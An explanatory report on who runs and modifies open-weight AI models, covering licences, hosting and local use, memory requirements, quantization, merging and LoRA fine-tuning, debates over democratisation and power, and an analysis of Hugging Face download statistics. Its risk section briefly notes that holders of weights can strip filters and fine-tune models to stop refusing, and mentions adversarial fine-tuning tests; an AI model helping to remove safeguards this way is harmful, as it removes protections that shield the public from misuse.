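# Who Runs and Modifies Open-Weight AI Models

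## What running and modifying an open-weight model involves

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training. A language model uses them to predict the next token, a unit of text that is often a piece of a word, from the text it has received so far. Anyone who has the parameters can run the model on a machine of their choice and modify it. A closed model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, stays on servers that its developer controls or rents, and users reach it through an app or a paid API (an interface that lets other software send requests).

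Meta was one of the first large companies to publish the parameters of a large language model. It released the model, LLaMa, in February 2023, according to *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* (Young, 2026). Meta also published the code for inference, which means running a trained model to get output. Many developers have since done the same, including Alibaba with its Qwen models, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI with its Kimi models, and OpenAI with gpt-oss.

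### Open weights and open source

People often call all of these models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objects. Its definition for AI, version 1.0, requires more than published weights. Users must be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. The developer must therefore publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data it cannot lawfully share, but must still describe them in full.

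Few open-weight models meet the definition. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data information the definition requires (*The State of Open Source AI*, 2026). Some models are fully open, and the same report mentions a Swiss public consortium that released parameters, data and training code together.

The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) notes that half of the ten most-used models carry a licence that the Initiative approves. An approved licence does not mean that the developer has disclosed the training data. Other developers write their own terms. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, its largest model, requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to models as a service and, together with its affiliates, takes in more than $20 million over twelve months.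 In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison credits Moonshot with consistently calling the model "open weight" rather than "open source".

Whether the missing data and code matter depends on what a person wants to do. The Open Source Initiative argues that without them outsiders cannot reproduce a model, trace where a bias entered it, or contribute much beyond "superficial fine-tuning". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, accepts that users can run open-weight models and train them further, but says they cannot customise them nearly as much as open-source ones. Some developers reply that the parameters are what a person needs to modify a model, since training a similar one from scratch costs far more and hardly counts as modification. The critics are right about auditing, but the developers' reply better fits how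 people run and adapt models day to day, because all the common methods of modification start from the finished parameters and none needs the original training data.

### What a person downloads

The main public website for sharing models and datasets is the Hugging Face Hub, run by the company Hugging Face. In late 2026, its *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models. Many of these are not chatbots, including image generators, translators, text-recognition models and embedding models, which are usually small and turn text or images into numbers for search or sorting. The Hub also publishes download figures, which count requests for files, not people.

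A copy of Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, an example of a large download, has 118 files and takes up 1.56 terabytes (TB). Nearly all of that is the parameters, which are split into 96 files, most of them about 17 gigabytes (GB) each. The other files include a 3-kilobyte licence, a settings file that records the model's dimensions, some short Python scripts that convert text and images into the form the model expects, and a "model card", in which the developer describes the model and reports its test scores.

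The parameter files use a format called safetensors, which stores arrays of numbers but no executable code. They do nothing until a separate program called an inference engine loads them into memory and carries out the arithmetic. That program can run with no connection to the developer.

### Ways to use a model

Users avoid most of the effort with hosted use, in which the model runs on a provider's servers and users send it text through an app or an API. Moonshot offers Kimi K3 this way through a website, phone apps, a coding tool and an API. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists the API price as $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million tokens of output. Other companies can sell the same model because its parameters are public. When Moonshot released them on 27 July 2026, Willison found seven providers already offering K3 on OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own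 price. OpenRouter is a router, a service that passes requests to many competing models and can count the traffic. The chipmaker NVIDIA also hosts K3 as a trial service under its own terms.

Self-hosting means running the model on machines the user controls, whether owned or rented. A customer can rent a server by the hour from a cloud company, copy the model's files onto it and start an inference engine such as vLLM, which handles many users at once. A company can do the same on servers in its own building. Red Hat, which sells software for this purpose, sees this practice especially in telecommunications and banking, where rules can require data to stay on the premises.

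Local use means self-hosting a model on a personal computer, phone or home server. The program Ollama downloads and starts a model with a single typed command. It relies on an inference engine called llama.cpp. Bevenius (2026), in *llama.cpp v1.0.0*, describes the engine as running models on anything from consumer machines to high-end company servers.

These arrangements differ in who is technically able to read the model's inputs and outputs, and in who can cut off a user's access.

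| Way of using the model | Who can read prompts and answers | Who can stop the use |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app or API | The developer | The developer, by refusing requests or closing the account |
| Another company's hosting service | The host, and the router if the request goes through one | The host or the router |
| Rented server | The customer; the cloud company only if it inspects the machine | The customer, or the cloud company by ending the rental |
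| Company's own servers | The company's administrators | The company |
| Personal computer | The user | The user |

A host has to hold the text in readable form at some point, because the model computes on it. Whether the host keeps a record afterwards depends on its policy and contracts. A cloud company that rents out a bare server knows who pays and how heavily the chips are used, but the prompts go to the customer's own software, so the company would have to break into the customer's machine to read them.

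The developer appears only in the first row. Once others have copied the parameters, the developer cannot disable those copies. It can take its files down from the Hub, but existing copies will still work. It can also enforce its licence in court, but only if it knows who is breaking the terms. K3's special clause concerns large hosting businesses, which are easy to find because they advertise what they sell, while someone breaking a licence at home is much harder to find.

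### How much memory a model needs

Running a model at a useful speed means holding all its parameters in fast memory, normally the memory of a graphics card or of a similar chip built for data centres (an accelerator). The size follows from a short formula:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish parameters at 16 bits each. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B has 27 billion parameters, so it needs 27 × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 GB of memory. That is too much for a high-end home graphics card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has 24 GB. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model takes 27 × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 GB and fits on the card.

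Running the model takes working memory in addition to the parameters. ApX's *Qwen 3.8 27B*, a page of hardware estimates, adds 2 GB for the model's running notes on a text of about 8,000 tokens and 2.5 GB for the software. The total is about 17 GB, which fits on the card with room to spare. (ApX counts in binary gigabytes, so it lists the 13.5 billion bytes of parameters as 12.57 GB.) The running notes grow by 256 kilobytes per token, so at the model's maximum of 262,000 tokens they alone would fill 64 GB, far more than the quantized parameters.

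Kimi K3 is about a hundred times larger. With 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, it needs 2,800 × 4 ÷ 8 = 1,400 GB, or 1.4 TB. The download is larger, at 1.56 TB, because the 4-bit format also stores a scaling number for each small block of parameters, and probably because some parts of the model use more than 4 bits per parameter. Holding even 1.4 TB would take 59 cards of 24 GB each.

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so much of its network is divided into blocks called experts, and only a few of them process each token. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, each token passes through 16 of 896 experts and uses 104 billion parameters. This takes a small fraction of the computation that using every expert would, but it saves no memory, because the next token may need different experts.

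The version of that card in Dell's section of the Hub lists only one compatible Dell server, a data-centre machine with Nvidia's B300 chips. Moonshot AI recommends systems with 64 or more accelerators. The two are consistent because one large server can hold the parameters, while the bigger system answers many users more efficiently.

Expensive desktop computers can run some very large models. K3's predecessor, Kimi K2, has one trillion parameters, so the formula gives 500 GB at 4 bits. Willison (2025) relayed a report from the developer Awni Hannun, who ran it on two Macs with 512 GB of memory each and called the speed "actually quite usable". Most home users have much less powerful hardware and choose much smaller models, which are less capable than the best ones.

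### Ways to modify a model

A derivative is a published model that someone has made from another model. The methods for making one vary greatly in effort, and the easiest involve no training.

To **quantize** a model, a program divides its parameters into small blocks, stores one scaling number for each block, and rounds every parameter to the nearest value that the chosen number of bits allows. Four bits allow sixteen values. The rounding slightly changes the model's behaviour. The loss of quality is usually small at 4 bits and becomes measurable at 3 bits or fewer. Some developers prepare for the rounding during training, as Moonshot did with K3, and others leave quantizing to outsiders. NVIDIA (2026), for instance, published a 4-bit version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B for developers who want a model ready to deploy. A repackager is an account that converts or compresses other people's models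 and uploads them again for easier use. The Hub shows repackagers' copies in the same list as the originals.

**Merging.** Two models that descend from the same original have parameters in matching positions. A merge combines them position by position, in the simplest case by averaging them. Someone might merge a descendant that is good at mathematics with one that is good at Japanese, hoping for a model that is reasonably good at both. Merging needs little computation and no training data, so a person can do it on an ordinary computer with enough memory and disk space. The result is hard to predict, so people often try several mixtures and keep the one that tests best.

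**Training an adapter.** Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, such as a few thousand questions with the desired answers. The training program compares the model's output with each example, calculates how each trainable parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts that parameter slightly. An adapter is a small set of parameters added to the model, and training it leaves the original parameters fixed.

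The most common kind of adapter, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, works on the large tables of numbers (matrices) that make up most of a model. For example, a matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA leaves these unchanged and trains two thin matrices: *B*, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A*, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product *BA* has the same shape as *W*, so the model can compute with *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. Together, *B* and *A* hold 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as *W*. The number 16 is the adapter's rank. Doubling the rank doubles the count of trained numbers and lets the adapter express more complicated changes.

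The finished adapter is a small file that its maker can share separately, for others to load on top of the original model. The maker can also permanently add *BA* to *W* and publish an ordinary-looking, full-size model.

**Full fine-tuning.** Training adjusts every parameter, so memory is again the obstacle. For each parameter, the computer must keep its value, the latest correction and a running history of past corrections. In a widely used set-up, this takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 432 GB for a model with 27 billion. An adapter with 0.8% as many parameters needs only about 3.4 GB at the same rate, plus 13.5 GB for the fixed original at 4 bits. The total of 17 GB leaves some space on a 24 GB card for intermediate results, so a patient hobbyist can train the adapter at home if the training texts are short. Full fine-tuning of the same model requires a server with several data-centre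 accelerators. Kimi K3 would need about 45 TB at the same rate per parameter.

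## Three views of who gains from open weights

People disagree about who benefits when a developer publishes a model's parameters. Some think access and power spread to anyone who wants them. Others think power stays with the few firms that own the computers, the data and the routes to customers. A third group worries that after a release nobody can recall the model or supervise its users. Each view implies something about who the users are, so evidence about users can test it.

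### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Much of the argument depends on what people mean by "democratising". Stability AI, Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face had all talked of democratising AI before *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) set out four things that such companies might mean.

Democratising use means making AI easy for many people to use, for instance through low prices or simple apps. Democratising development means letting more people help to design, build and adapt the systems. For example, Hugging Face coordinated more than a thousand volunteers, with funding from the French government, to build BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Democratising profits means sharing out the money through taxes, donations or a promise by firms to give away part of any enormous windfall. Democratising governance means giving the people AI affects a say in how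 others build, share and use it, through legislation, public hearings or citizens' assemblies.

These aims can conflict. Software that finds new medicines is useful to fairly few researchers, but someone could also use it to find new poisons. The public might well vote to restrict it, and then democratic governance would mean less democratic use. Seger and colleagues put governance first because, they argue, wider access is good only if the people it affects want it.

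Publishing a model's parameters directly helps people use the model and develop it further. It spreads profits less directly, since users save on fees and other companies can sell the model, but the developer doesn't share its own earnings. The effect on governance is mixed, because each user can decide how to run their own copy, but the public can no longer reverse the release. Even a developer's decision to limit access may not work. Meta at first shared LLaMa's parameters only with researchers and others it approved case by case, and someone leaked them a week later.

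### Open weights spread access and power

A company that buys a closed model through an API depends on its supplier's prices, rules and survival. Mozilla describes the alternative as "owning your infrastructure instead of renting someone else's". Its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, says that "who has the power to shape, audit, and improve" the models now matters more than access. The Open Source Initiative attributes the growth of open models partly to users' desire for privacy, security and "the ability to own and control implementation decisions".

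Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known version of this case in a July 2024 open letter titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He argued that organisations need to adapt models to their own data, avoid being tied to one supplier, and keep sensitive information off other companies' servers. He compared Meta's Llama models with Linux, the free operating system that overtook proprietary versions of Unix. He also argued that openness would stop a few companies from holding all the power.

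Meta has not held that position consistently. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", which SiliconANGLE (2025) took as a retreat from the letter. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta mixed open and proprietary releases over the next year. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a single consumer graphics card. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reports that the model carries Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. In October Meta published the parameters of a far larger model, Muse Spark Open, under its own licence with "limited commercial terms". *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) notes that the company is keeping a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, proprietary.

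In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Meta published alongside Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg takes the argument further. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human ability, and wants to "distribute it widely". He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even with a bad case, but that justice would be fairer than it is today if everyone had one. Similarly, he thinks a single owner of the best hacking tool could break into almost anything, whereas wide ownership would let everyone strengthen their defences.

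The courtroom example works only if everyone's lawyer is about equally good. But elsewhere in the essay, Zuckerberg expects the police and armed forces to keep criminals in check because they will have "more compute to generate significantly more intelligence from the same models". If extra computing power gives the police an advantage, it gives large companies one too. He also doesn't expect most people to download anything. He promises free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more computing power. More people would use AI this way, but presumably on Meta's machines, with Meta in charge of the service.

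If open weights spread power, many people and organisations should be running models on machines they control and adapting them to their own needs. They should be able to keep doing so when a developer or host withdraws. Millions of people using an open-weight model through someone else's app would be evidence of wide access but little independence.

### Power stays with the owners of computers, data and distribution

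David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West think this hope is based too much on the history of open-source software. In a 2023 working paper, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2023), they wrote that AI relies on "costly resources currently pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies". They developed the argument in "Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters", published in *Nature* in November 2024. They asked what openness changes about each part of a large AI system: models, data, labour, development software and computing power.

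They granted that open models let outsiders inspect, reuse and build on existing work. But downloading the parameters does not give someone the training data, the workers who prepared it, or the computers needed to train a rival or serve millions of customers. They concluded that openness alone does not change the concentration of power in AI, and that companies often use talk of openness to increase it.

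A company can gain a good deal by giving a model away. Outsiders find uses for it, write tools for it and improve it at no cost to the company. Nolan notes that Llama gave Meta influence over the wider industry even while its rivals earned more by selling access. Zuckerberg openly gave Meta's business reasons in his 2024 letter: it did not make its money by selling access to models, and it wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed platform.

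Muse Spark Open is a good test of how much independence users gain from being able to download a model. A person can run it at home on two Mac Studio computers with 512 GB of memory each, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model's 816 billion parameters take up 1,632 GB at 16 bits each and 816 GB at 8 bits, so the two computers, with 1,024 GB between them, can hold it only in compressed form. Few households own even one such machine. Most other users will have to rent access to the model, and Meta lists seven services that sell it through an API. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own three of the four places Meta names for downloading the parameters.

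Renting an open-weight model still leaves customers freer than renting a closed one, because they can often switch to another host that runs the same model, as customers of Kimi K3 can. A market can therefore have many competing hosts even when it has very few important model makers.

Makers keep the power to shape each model and to decide whether there will be another. The Open Source Initiative, which favours openness, concedes that when developers withhold data and code, "upstream development decisions become the defaults downstream". Makers can also stop supporting a model that is still widely used. Meta's Llama models were still the most downloaded Western ones around the start of 2026, although Meta no longer updated or supported them, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. Users kept the models they had, but anyone who wanted a better version had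 to get it elsewhere.

Mozilla now thinks the most important layer is the "agentic harness", the software around a model that determines what information it can access, what it retains and what actions it can take. A firm that controlled the most popular harness could hold much of the power even if every model inside it were open.

Open models earn only about 4% of the revenue by Mozilla's count, far below their share of use. Users gain by saving the difference, while closed developers keep most of the income that pays for training the next generation of models.

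If the critics are right, most use should depend on a few model makers and hosts, and customers should find it hard to leave them. Counting only the makers could mislead. Interconnects found that published fine-tunes had become concentrated on five organisations' models, but many thousands of independent people could have made those fine-tunes.

### Nobody can recall or supervise released weights

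In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accepted that openness had so far brought large net benefits in most software and most AI. They did not think the models of 2023 were capable enough to pose the most extreme risks, but they expected some later models to pose them, for instance by helping people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They argued that developers should not release the parameters of such models, "at least initially".

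They first argue that open weights weaken safeguards. The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and ban customers. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the filters and fine-tune it to stop refusing. With enough skill and computing power, they can also train it to be better at something harmful, with nobody overseeing the work. If serious harm follows, the developer cannot undo the release. It can publish a corrected version, but users need not install it, and anyone exploiting the flaw has a good reason not to.

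Defenders of open weights often answer that open-source software has proved secure because many people look for its bugs. Seger and colleagues think the comparison fails for highly capable models. Flaws in a model take a lot of time and money to investigate and are seldom simple to fix, and the fixes may never reach copies already in use. Zuckerberg's argument about hacking is partly about using AI to repair ordinary software. He could be right that widely available models will make other programs safer even if Seger and colleagues are right that nobody can reliably repair the models themselves.

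The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, supports the main points: outsiders can remove an open-weight model's safeguards more easily, its use is harder to monitor, and its release is irreversible. But it adds that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards, and that taking a model down from a site such as Hugging Face significantly hinders casual misusers, though determined ones can find another copy. The main concern is therefore a small number of highly motivated people.

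Developers can also try to make a model less dangerous before they release it. OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss models as an attacker might and reported that the resulting models did not reach its thresholds for high capability. Developers can also remove harmful material from the training data. This can work ten times better against malicious fine-tuning than defences added afterwards, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. The experts are uncertain how well any of these measures work against real attackers.

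People also disagree about how much comfort to take from the past. Zuckerberg points out that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and that this has "rarely become a significant issue". *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for advanced open-weight models, grants that there has been no widespread catastrophic misuse but adds that this "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". That claim is too strong, because years without a catastrophe are some evidence of safety. But they are a poor guide to models much more capable than any released so far.

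Governance is the most important of the four meanings of democratisation here. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training, tested it against its own framework and judged it fit for release. That decision will affect people in every country, and almost none of them had a say in it.

If this worry is justified, there should be many users whom nobody can see, some of them harmful. People who work in private leave few records, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as who owns suitable hardware, how often people download models without safeguards, and which crimes investigators can trace to a particular model. Finding few harmful users would be only partly reassuring, because one capable attacker could do enormous damage.

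### The facts in dispute

Some people hope that open weights spread power, and others fear unsupervised use. Both groups broadly expect many users to run and change models on their own machines, but they disagree about whether to welcome it. Critics of concentration instead expect a few hosts to handle most of the use. Those hosts could monitor their customers and cut them off, which would reduce users' independence but make oversight easier.

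Reality could be a mixture, with hosts carrying nearly all the traffic and the most dangerous use taking place on a few private machines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* allows that some models might enable acute misuse if developers release them openly, while others might concentrate a great deal of power if they stay closed.

No survey of users can settle how much risk is worth taking, or who should decide. Evidence can help with these questions:

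- How many people and organisations are behind the download counts?
- What share of use goes through hosting companies, how many such companies matter, and how easily can a customer switch?
- Do companies that adopt open-weight models run and adapt them on their own servers, or do they mostly rent them as they would a closed model?
- How capable are the models that people run at home? A million people with small models would have gained privacy and some independence, but would add little to the most extreme risks.
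- Who modifies models, and how deeply? Some people only compress a copy, while others spend months training a model for a neglected language.
- Do researchers, public bodies and users in poorer countries have the computers and skills to benefit from the access that open weights give them?
- How many users do harm, and how much of that harm depends on open weights? *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats the added risk over closed models as unclear.
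- Who is in a position to notice dangerous use, and can they stop it?

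## What download counts show about users

The 3,000 most popular models on the Hugging Face Hub received 2.81 billion downloads in the 30 days to 9 July 2026, according to Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*. That is about 216 downloads for each of the 13 million users that Hugging Face (2026) reported for 2025. One small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 255.4 million of those downloads, or about 99 every second. Most of these downloads must have come from software running unattended.

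### How Hugging Face counts a download

Hugging Face adds one to a model's download count each time a computer requests what the site calls a query file. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the default query file is config.json or a similar settings file. Counting only query files avoids recording one person's download of Kimi K3 more than a hundred times, once for each file in the model's folder.

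The server counts both GET requests, which fetch the file, and HEAD requests, which fetch only details about it, such as its size. Programs often send a HEAD request to check whether a saved copy is still current, so a researcher who downloads a model's parameters once and loads the model every morning can add to the count every day. The count can also rise when someone fetches only the settings file, which is separate from the parameters and usually only a few kilobytes long.

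How Hugging Face counts downloads depends on the software. GGUF, the format that llama.cpp reads, usually packs a complete model into one file, and repackagers often offer the same model at several levels of compression. Hugging Face counts every GGUF file, so someone who copies the whole folder adds a download for each version, though most people take only one version. Some other models are undercounted. In the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, someone explains that a model without a recognised query file can stay at zero even when people download its parameters.

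Hugging Face does not merge repeated requests from the same user in its public download figures for models, according to its *Hub documentation*. For datasets, however, it counts all the files that one internet address requests within five minutes as a single download (*Datasets Download Stats*).

Even the all-time totals are not final. Users in another forum thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, reported drops from one day to the next, and a reply advised treating them as revisions to the counter.

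### What raises and lowers the count

Automated testing is a large source of extra downloads. When programmers change software, a server commonly tests it, often on a fresh machine with no saved files, and downloads a small model each time. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, whose tests automatically downloaded OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone was using. A team that ran such a test 500 times a day would add 182,500 downloads a year.

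Some people also download a model repeatedly to make it look popular (Praas, Balland and Ríos, *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads*, 2025). Some of the Hub's traffic now comes from AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Hugging Face has begun to publish data on coding agents that call the Hub directly. Anthropic's Claude Code made 44.4% of those calls in July 2026 (The AI Wire, *Hugging Face Hub analysis*, 2026).

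Hub download counts can miss users in other ways too. A bank that copies a model to its servers once and offers it to 50,000 employees may add only one download. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) notes that cloud companies also keep their own copies, and that many people get models from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Ollama has its own model library. Within about a month of its release, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash had 27.2% of the open-model traffic on OpenRouter, but its Hub downloads were not comparably high.

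These errors do not cancel out, because they affect different models. Small models load quickly, so programmers prefer them for automated tests, and they gain the most false downloads as a result. Large models tend to run on shared servers, where one copy can serve many people.

DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, had 24.8 million downloads by 23 May 2026. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the model would fill fourteen 24 GB graphics cards, so only a small fraction of those downloads can come from people who went on to run the full model at home.

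### One download per user per day

Longpre and colleagues, some of whom work at Hugging Face, used internal records to remove many of the repeat downloads. They studied weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025 and counted at most one download per user, per model, per day. They then dropped every model with fewer than 200 total downloads. The remaining 851,000 of the Hub's 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6% of downloads.

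Their total for those five years was 2.2 billion, less than Friedman's raw count for a single month of 2026. Growth explains part of the difference, but repeated requests probably explain much of it.

Old models also distort the counts, because outdated software keeps loading models from before 2023 that few people still deliberately choose. In their main analysis, the researchers therefore counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. A revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* tests this choice in two ways, by removing the age limit and by shortening it to six months. The broad trend over time holds in both tests, but without a limit the older embedding models make up a much larger share of downloads.

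The method still does not count people. A server that fetches a model every day adds 365 downloads a year, while someone who downloads it once and uses it all year adds one. If Hugging Face recognises users by internet address for models, as it does for datasets, people in an office who share one address may count as a single user.

Removing repeat downloads can reverse a ranking. In the year to August 2025, models from DeepSeek's account received 9.6% of the downloads in this study, and models from Qwen's account received 4.6%. Qwen is far ahead in raw counts, with about 700 million downloads by January 2026, compared with Lambert and Brand's figure of 128.2 million for DeepSeek. The studies cover different periods and selections of models, but the reversal suggests that a large part of Qwen's lead comes from machines that repeatedly download the same small models.

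### Shares of makers, not of users

In the study, 38.7% of downloads were of models uploaded by "unaffiliated users", meaning independent people. This is the study's most commonly misread result, because it sounds like the share of downloads that independent people made. Downloads are grouped by who uploaded the model, so a bank that downloads a hobbyist's model adds to the unaffiliated share, and a hobbyist who downloads DeepSeek-R1 adds to China's.

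Hugging Face's spring review reports that independent developers rose "from 17% to 39% of all downloads", at times accounting for "more than half of total usage". These developers are the people who made or repackaged the models, though the wording makes it easier to mistake them for the people who use them.

The unaffiliated share of downloads was 38.7% over the whole five years, under the one-year age limit, and 33.8% for models uploaded between August 2024 and August 2025. Both shares were spread unevenly across contributors. Two individual accounts, Bingsu and lllyasviel, received 10% of all downloads over the five years, more than a quarter of the unaffiliated total. Both accounts are best known for add-ons to image generators.

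### How popular are Chinese models?

Published estimates of Chinese models' share of downloads range from 17% to 56%. They differ mainly in which models they include and how they treat models with no home country.

| Chinese share | Source | Models and period | Repeated downloads | Makers with no country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.1% | Longpre and colleagues | All types, uploaded August 2024 to August 2025 | At most one per user, model and day | Included in the total |
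| 41% | Hugging Face | Downloads from February 2025 to February 2026 | Probably all counted | Probably left out |
| Over 45% | Praas and colleagues | Top models, 2025 downloads within a year of release | All counted | Unclear |
| 56% | Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 text-generating models, November 2023 to March 2026 | All counted, apart from early outliers | None in the sample |

In the study by Longpre and colleagues, 33.8% of downloads were of models from unaffiliated users and 23.8% were of models from international or online groups. The second category includes repackagers, so a compressed copy of Qwen from the LM Studio community does not count as Chinese. Only the remaining 42.4% of downloads were of models assigned to a country. Of those, 40% were of Chinese models (17.1% of all downloads) and 37% were of American models.

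Those figures are very close to Hugging Face's. The company's spring review puts China's share at 41%, and daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* adds the dates and an American share of 36.5%, for a combined 77.5%. But Hugging Face's review also attributes about half of all downloads to models from individuals and from groups without a clear location, which would leave much less than 77.5% for the two countries. The 41% therefore probably excludes those models, which could explain nearly all of the gap between 41% and 17.1%. The match with Hugging Face's figures could also be partly luck, because the periods overlap by only about six months and the two sources treat repeats differently.

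Lambert and Brand get a higher figure because they track only the main text-generating models from established developers in China, the United States and Europe, and omit image generators and embedding models. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion of the group's 2.04 billion downloads, or 56%.

Their longer period includes the years before Chinese models took the lead in the summer of 2025. This lowers the Chinese share, so the longer period is not the reason. Subtracting their totals for March 2025 gives a Chinese share of about 62% for the following twelve months.

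Lambert and Brand's figure is the most relevant for seeing which companies' text generators developers download most often. Longpre and colleagues' 17.1% is the most relevant for seeing which accounts users get their files from, including repackaged copies. Neither figure measures how many of the users are in China.

### Alibaba's three billion

In August 2026 Alibaba announced that its models had gained more than 3 billion downloads in six months (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). This is much larger than the 942.1 million Qwen downloads that Lambert and Brand had counted in total by March.

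The two periods barely overlap, and downloads were rising quickly. Qwen had 153.6 million downloads in February 2026 alone. Hugging Face counted 2,045 million for 2026 up to its August report, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. That implies well over 300 million a month after February. Part of the increase probably comes from a difference in method, since Lambert and Brand left out Qwen's embedding models.

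Alibaba's figure is still about a billion higher than Hugging Face's, even though it covers a shorter period. Downloads from ModelScope and elsewhere could account for the difference, or 3 billion could be an all-time total. Qwen's developers reported 700 million Hugging Face downloads in January, according to EHangzhou's *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026). Adding 2,045 million gives about 2.7 billion, so only about 300 million would need to come from other sites. Rai and The Next Web both attribute the 3 billion figure to an emailed company statement, and neither reports how Alibaba calculated it.

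Qwen leads on either count. In 2026, Hugging Face recorded almost five times as many downloads for Qwen as for Google (418 million) and nine times as many as for Meta (227 million).

Cleaning the data can matter as much as the choice of period. Praas and colleagues counted more than 750 million downloads in 2025 for the small Qwen2.5 models alone, more than the total for all Qwen models combined in January 2026. Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from their data up to July 2025, which may be why their totals are lower.

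### A few models get nearly all the downloads

Hugging Face's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026*, published on 14 August 2026, analyzes the Hub's 2.96 million public models. According to The AI Wire's summary of the analysis, 1.5% of the models, or about 44,000, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, while 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads each.

In the spring review, about half of the models had fewer than 200 downloads. New uploads since then cannot explain a rise to 85.6% in August 2026. That figure would mean only about 426,000 models had reached 200 downloads, yet Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 a year earlier with a stricter way of counting. Hugging Face may have revised its totals or changed how it calculates them. The two percentages do not show that the Hub suddenly became more unequal.

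The spring review also wrongly attributes 49.6% of downloads to the 200 most downloaded models, or 0.01% of all models. The figure comes from Longpre and colleagues, who combined the top 200 models from *each* of 265 weeks. Many models appeared repeatedly, but the combined list still had 2,875 different models, which together accounted for the 49.6%.

A claim close to the mistaken one might be true of raw download counts in a single month. In Friedman's sample for July 2026, the top ten models had 24.8% of downloads and the top hundred had 53.4%. The shares for the whole Hub would be slightly lower, because his sample included only the top 3,000 models.

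Concentration among developers has gone both down and up. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads. Then image generators such as Stable Diffusion drew in thousands of hobbyists, and the share of developers outside the top twenty grew from 20% to more than half. To measure such changes, Longpre and colleagues use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each developer's share and adds up the results:

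HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index of download concentration would be 0.1 if ten developers each had a tenth of the downloads, and 1 if a single developer had them all. It fell until 2024 and began to rise in 2025, as DeepSeek and Qwen grew.

This partly supports the critics who think open weights leave power with a few firms, but downloads are a poor measure of power. The revised version of the study replaces the term "market power" with "usage share" and states that downloads do not measure revenue or deployment.

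Download counts are also a poor guide to who has power over users. No model from 2026 is in the top 25, and thirteen of the 25 date from 2022. Many are small tools that developers built into other software years ago and have had little reason to replace, and their makers have little power over the people who use them.

Interest in newer models, by contrast, tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face's spring review. Many people apparently download a new model to try it and then move on. Some of the millions of models with few downloads are abandoned experiments, but others could be in daily use by the one person or company that made them.

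### Most downloads are of very small models

In Hugging Face's summer analysis, models with fewer than 1 billion parameters had 83% of all-time downloads, and models above 100 billion had 1%. In an earlier analysis on Hugging Face's blog, which covered the 50 most downloaded accounts, models below 1 billion had 92% of downloads. Lambert and Brand, however, found that the most popular size was 7 to 9 billion parameters, with 33.8% of downloads.

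The results are compatible because Lambert and Brand count only models that generate text, while Hugging Face counts all models, including embedding models. The most popular embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has only about 23 million parameters and can run on almost any computer.

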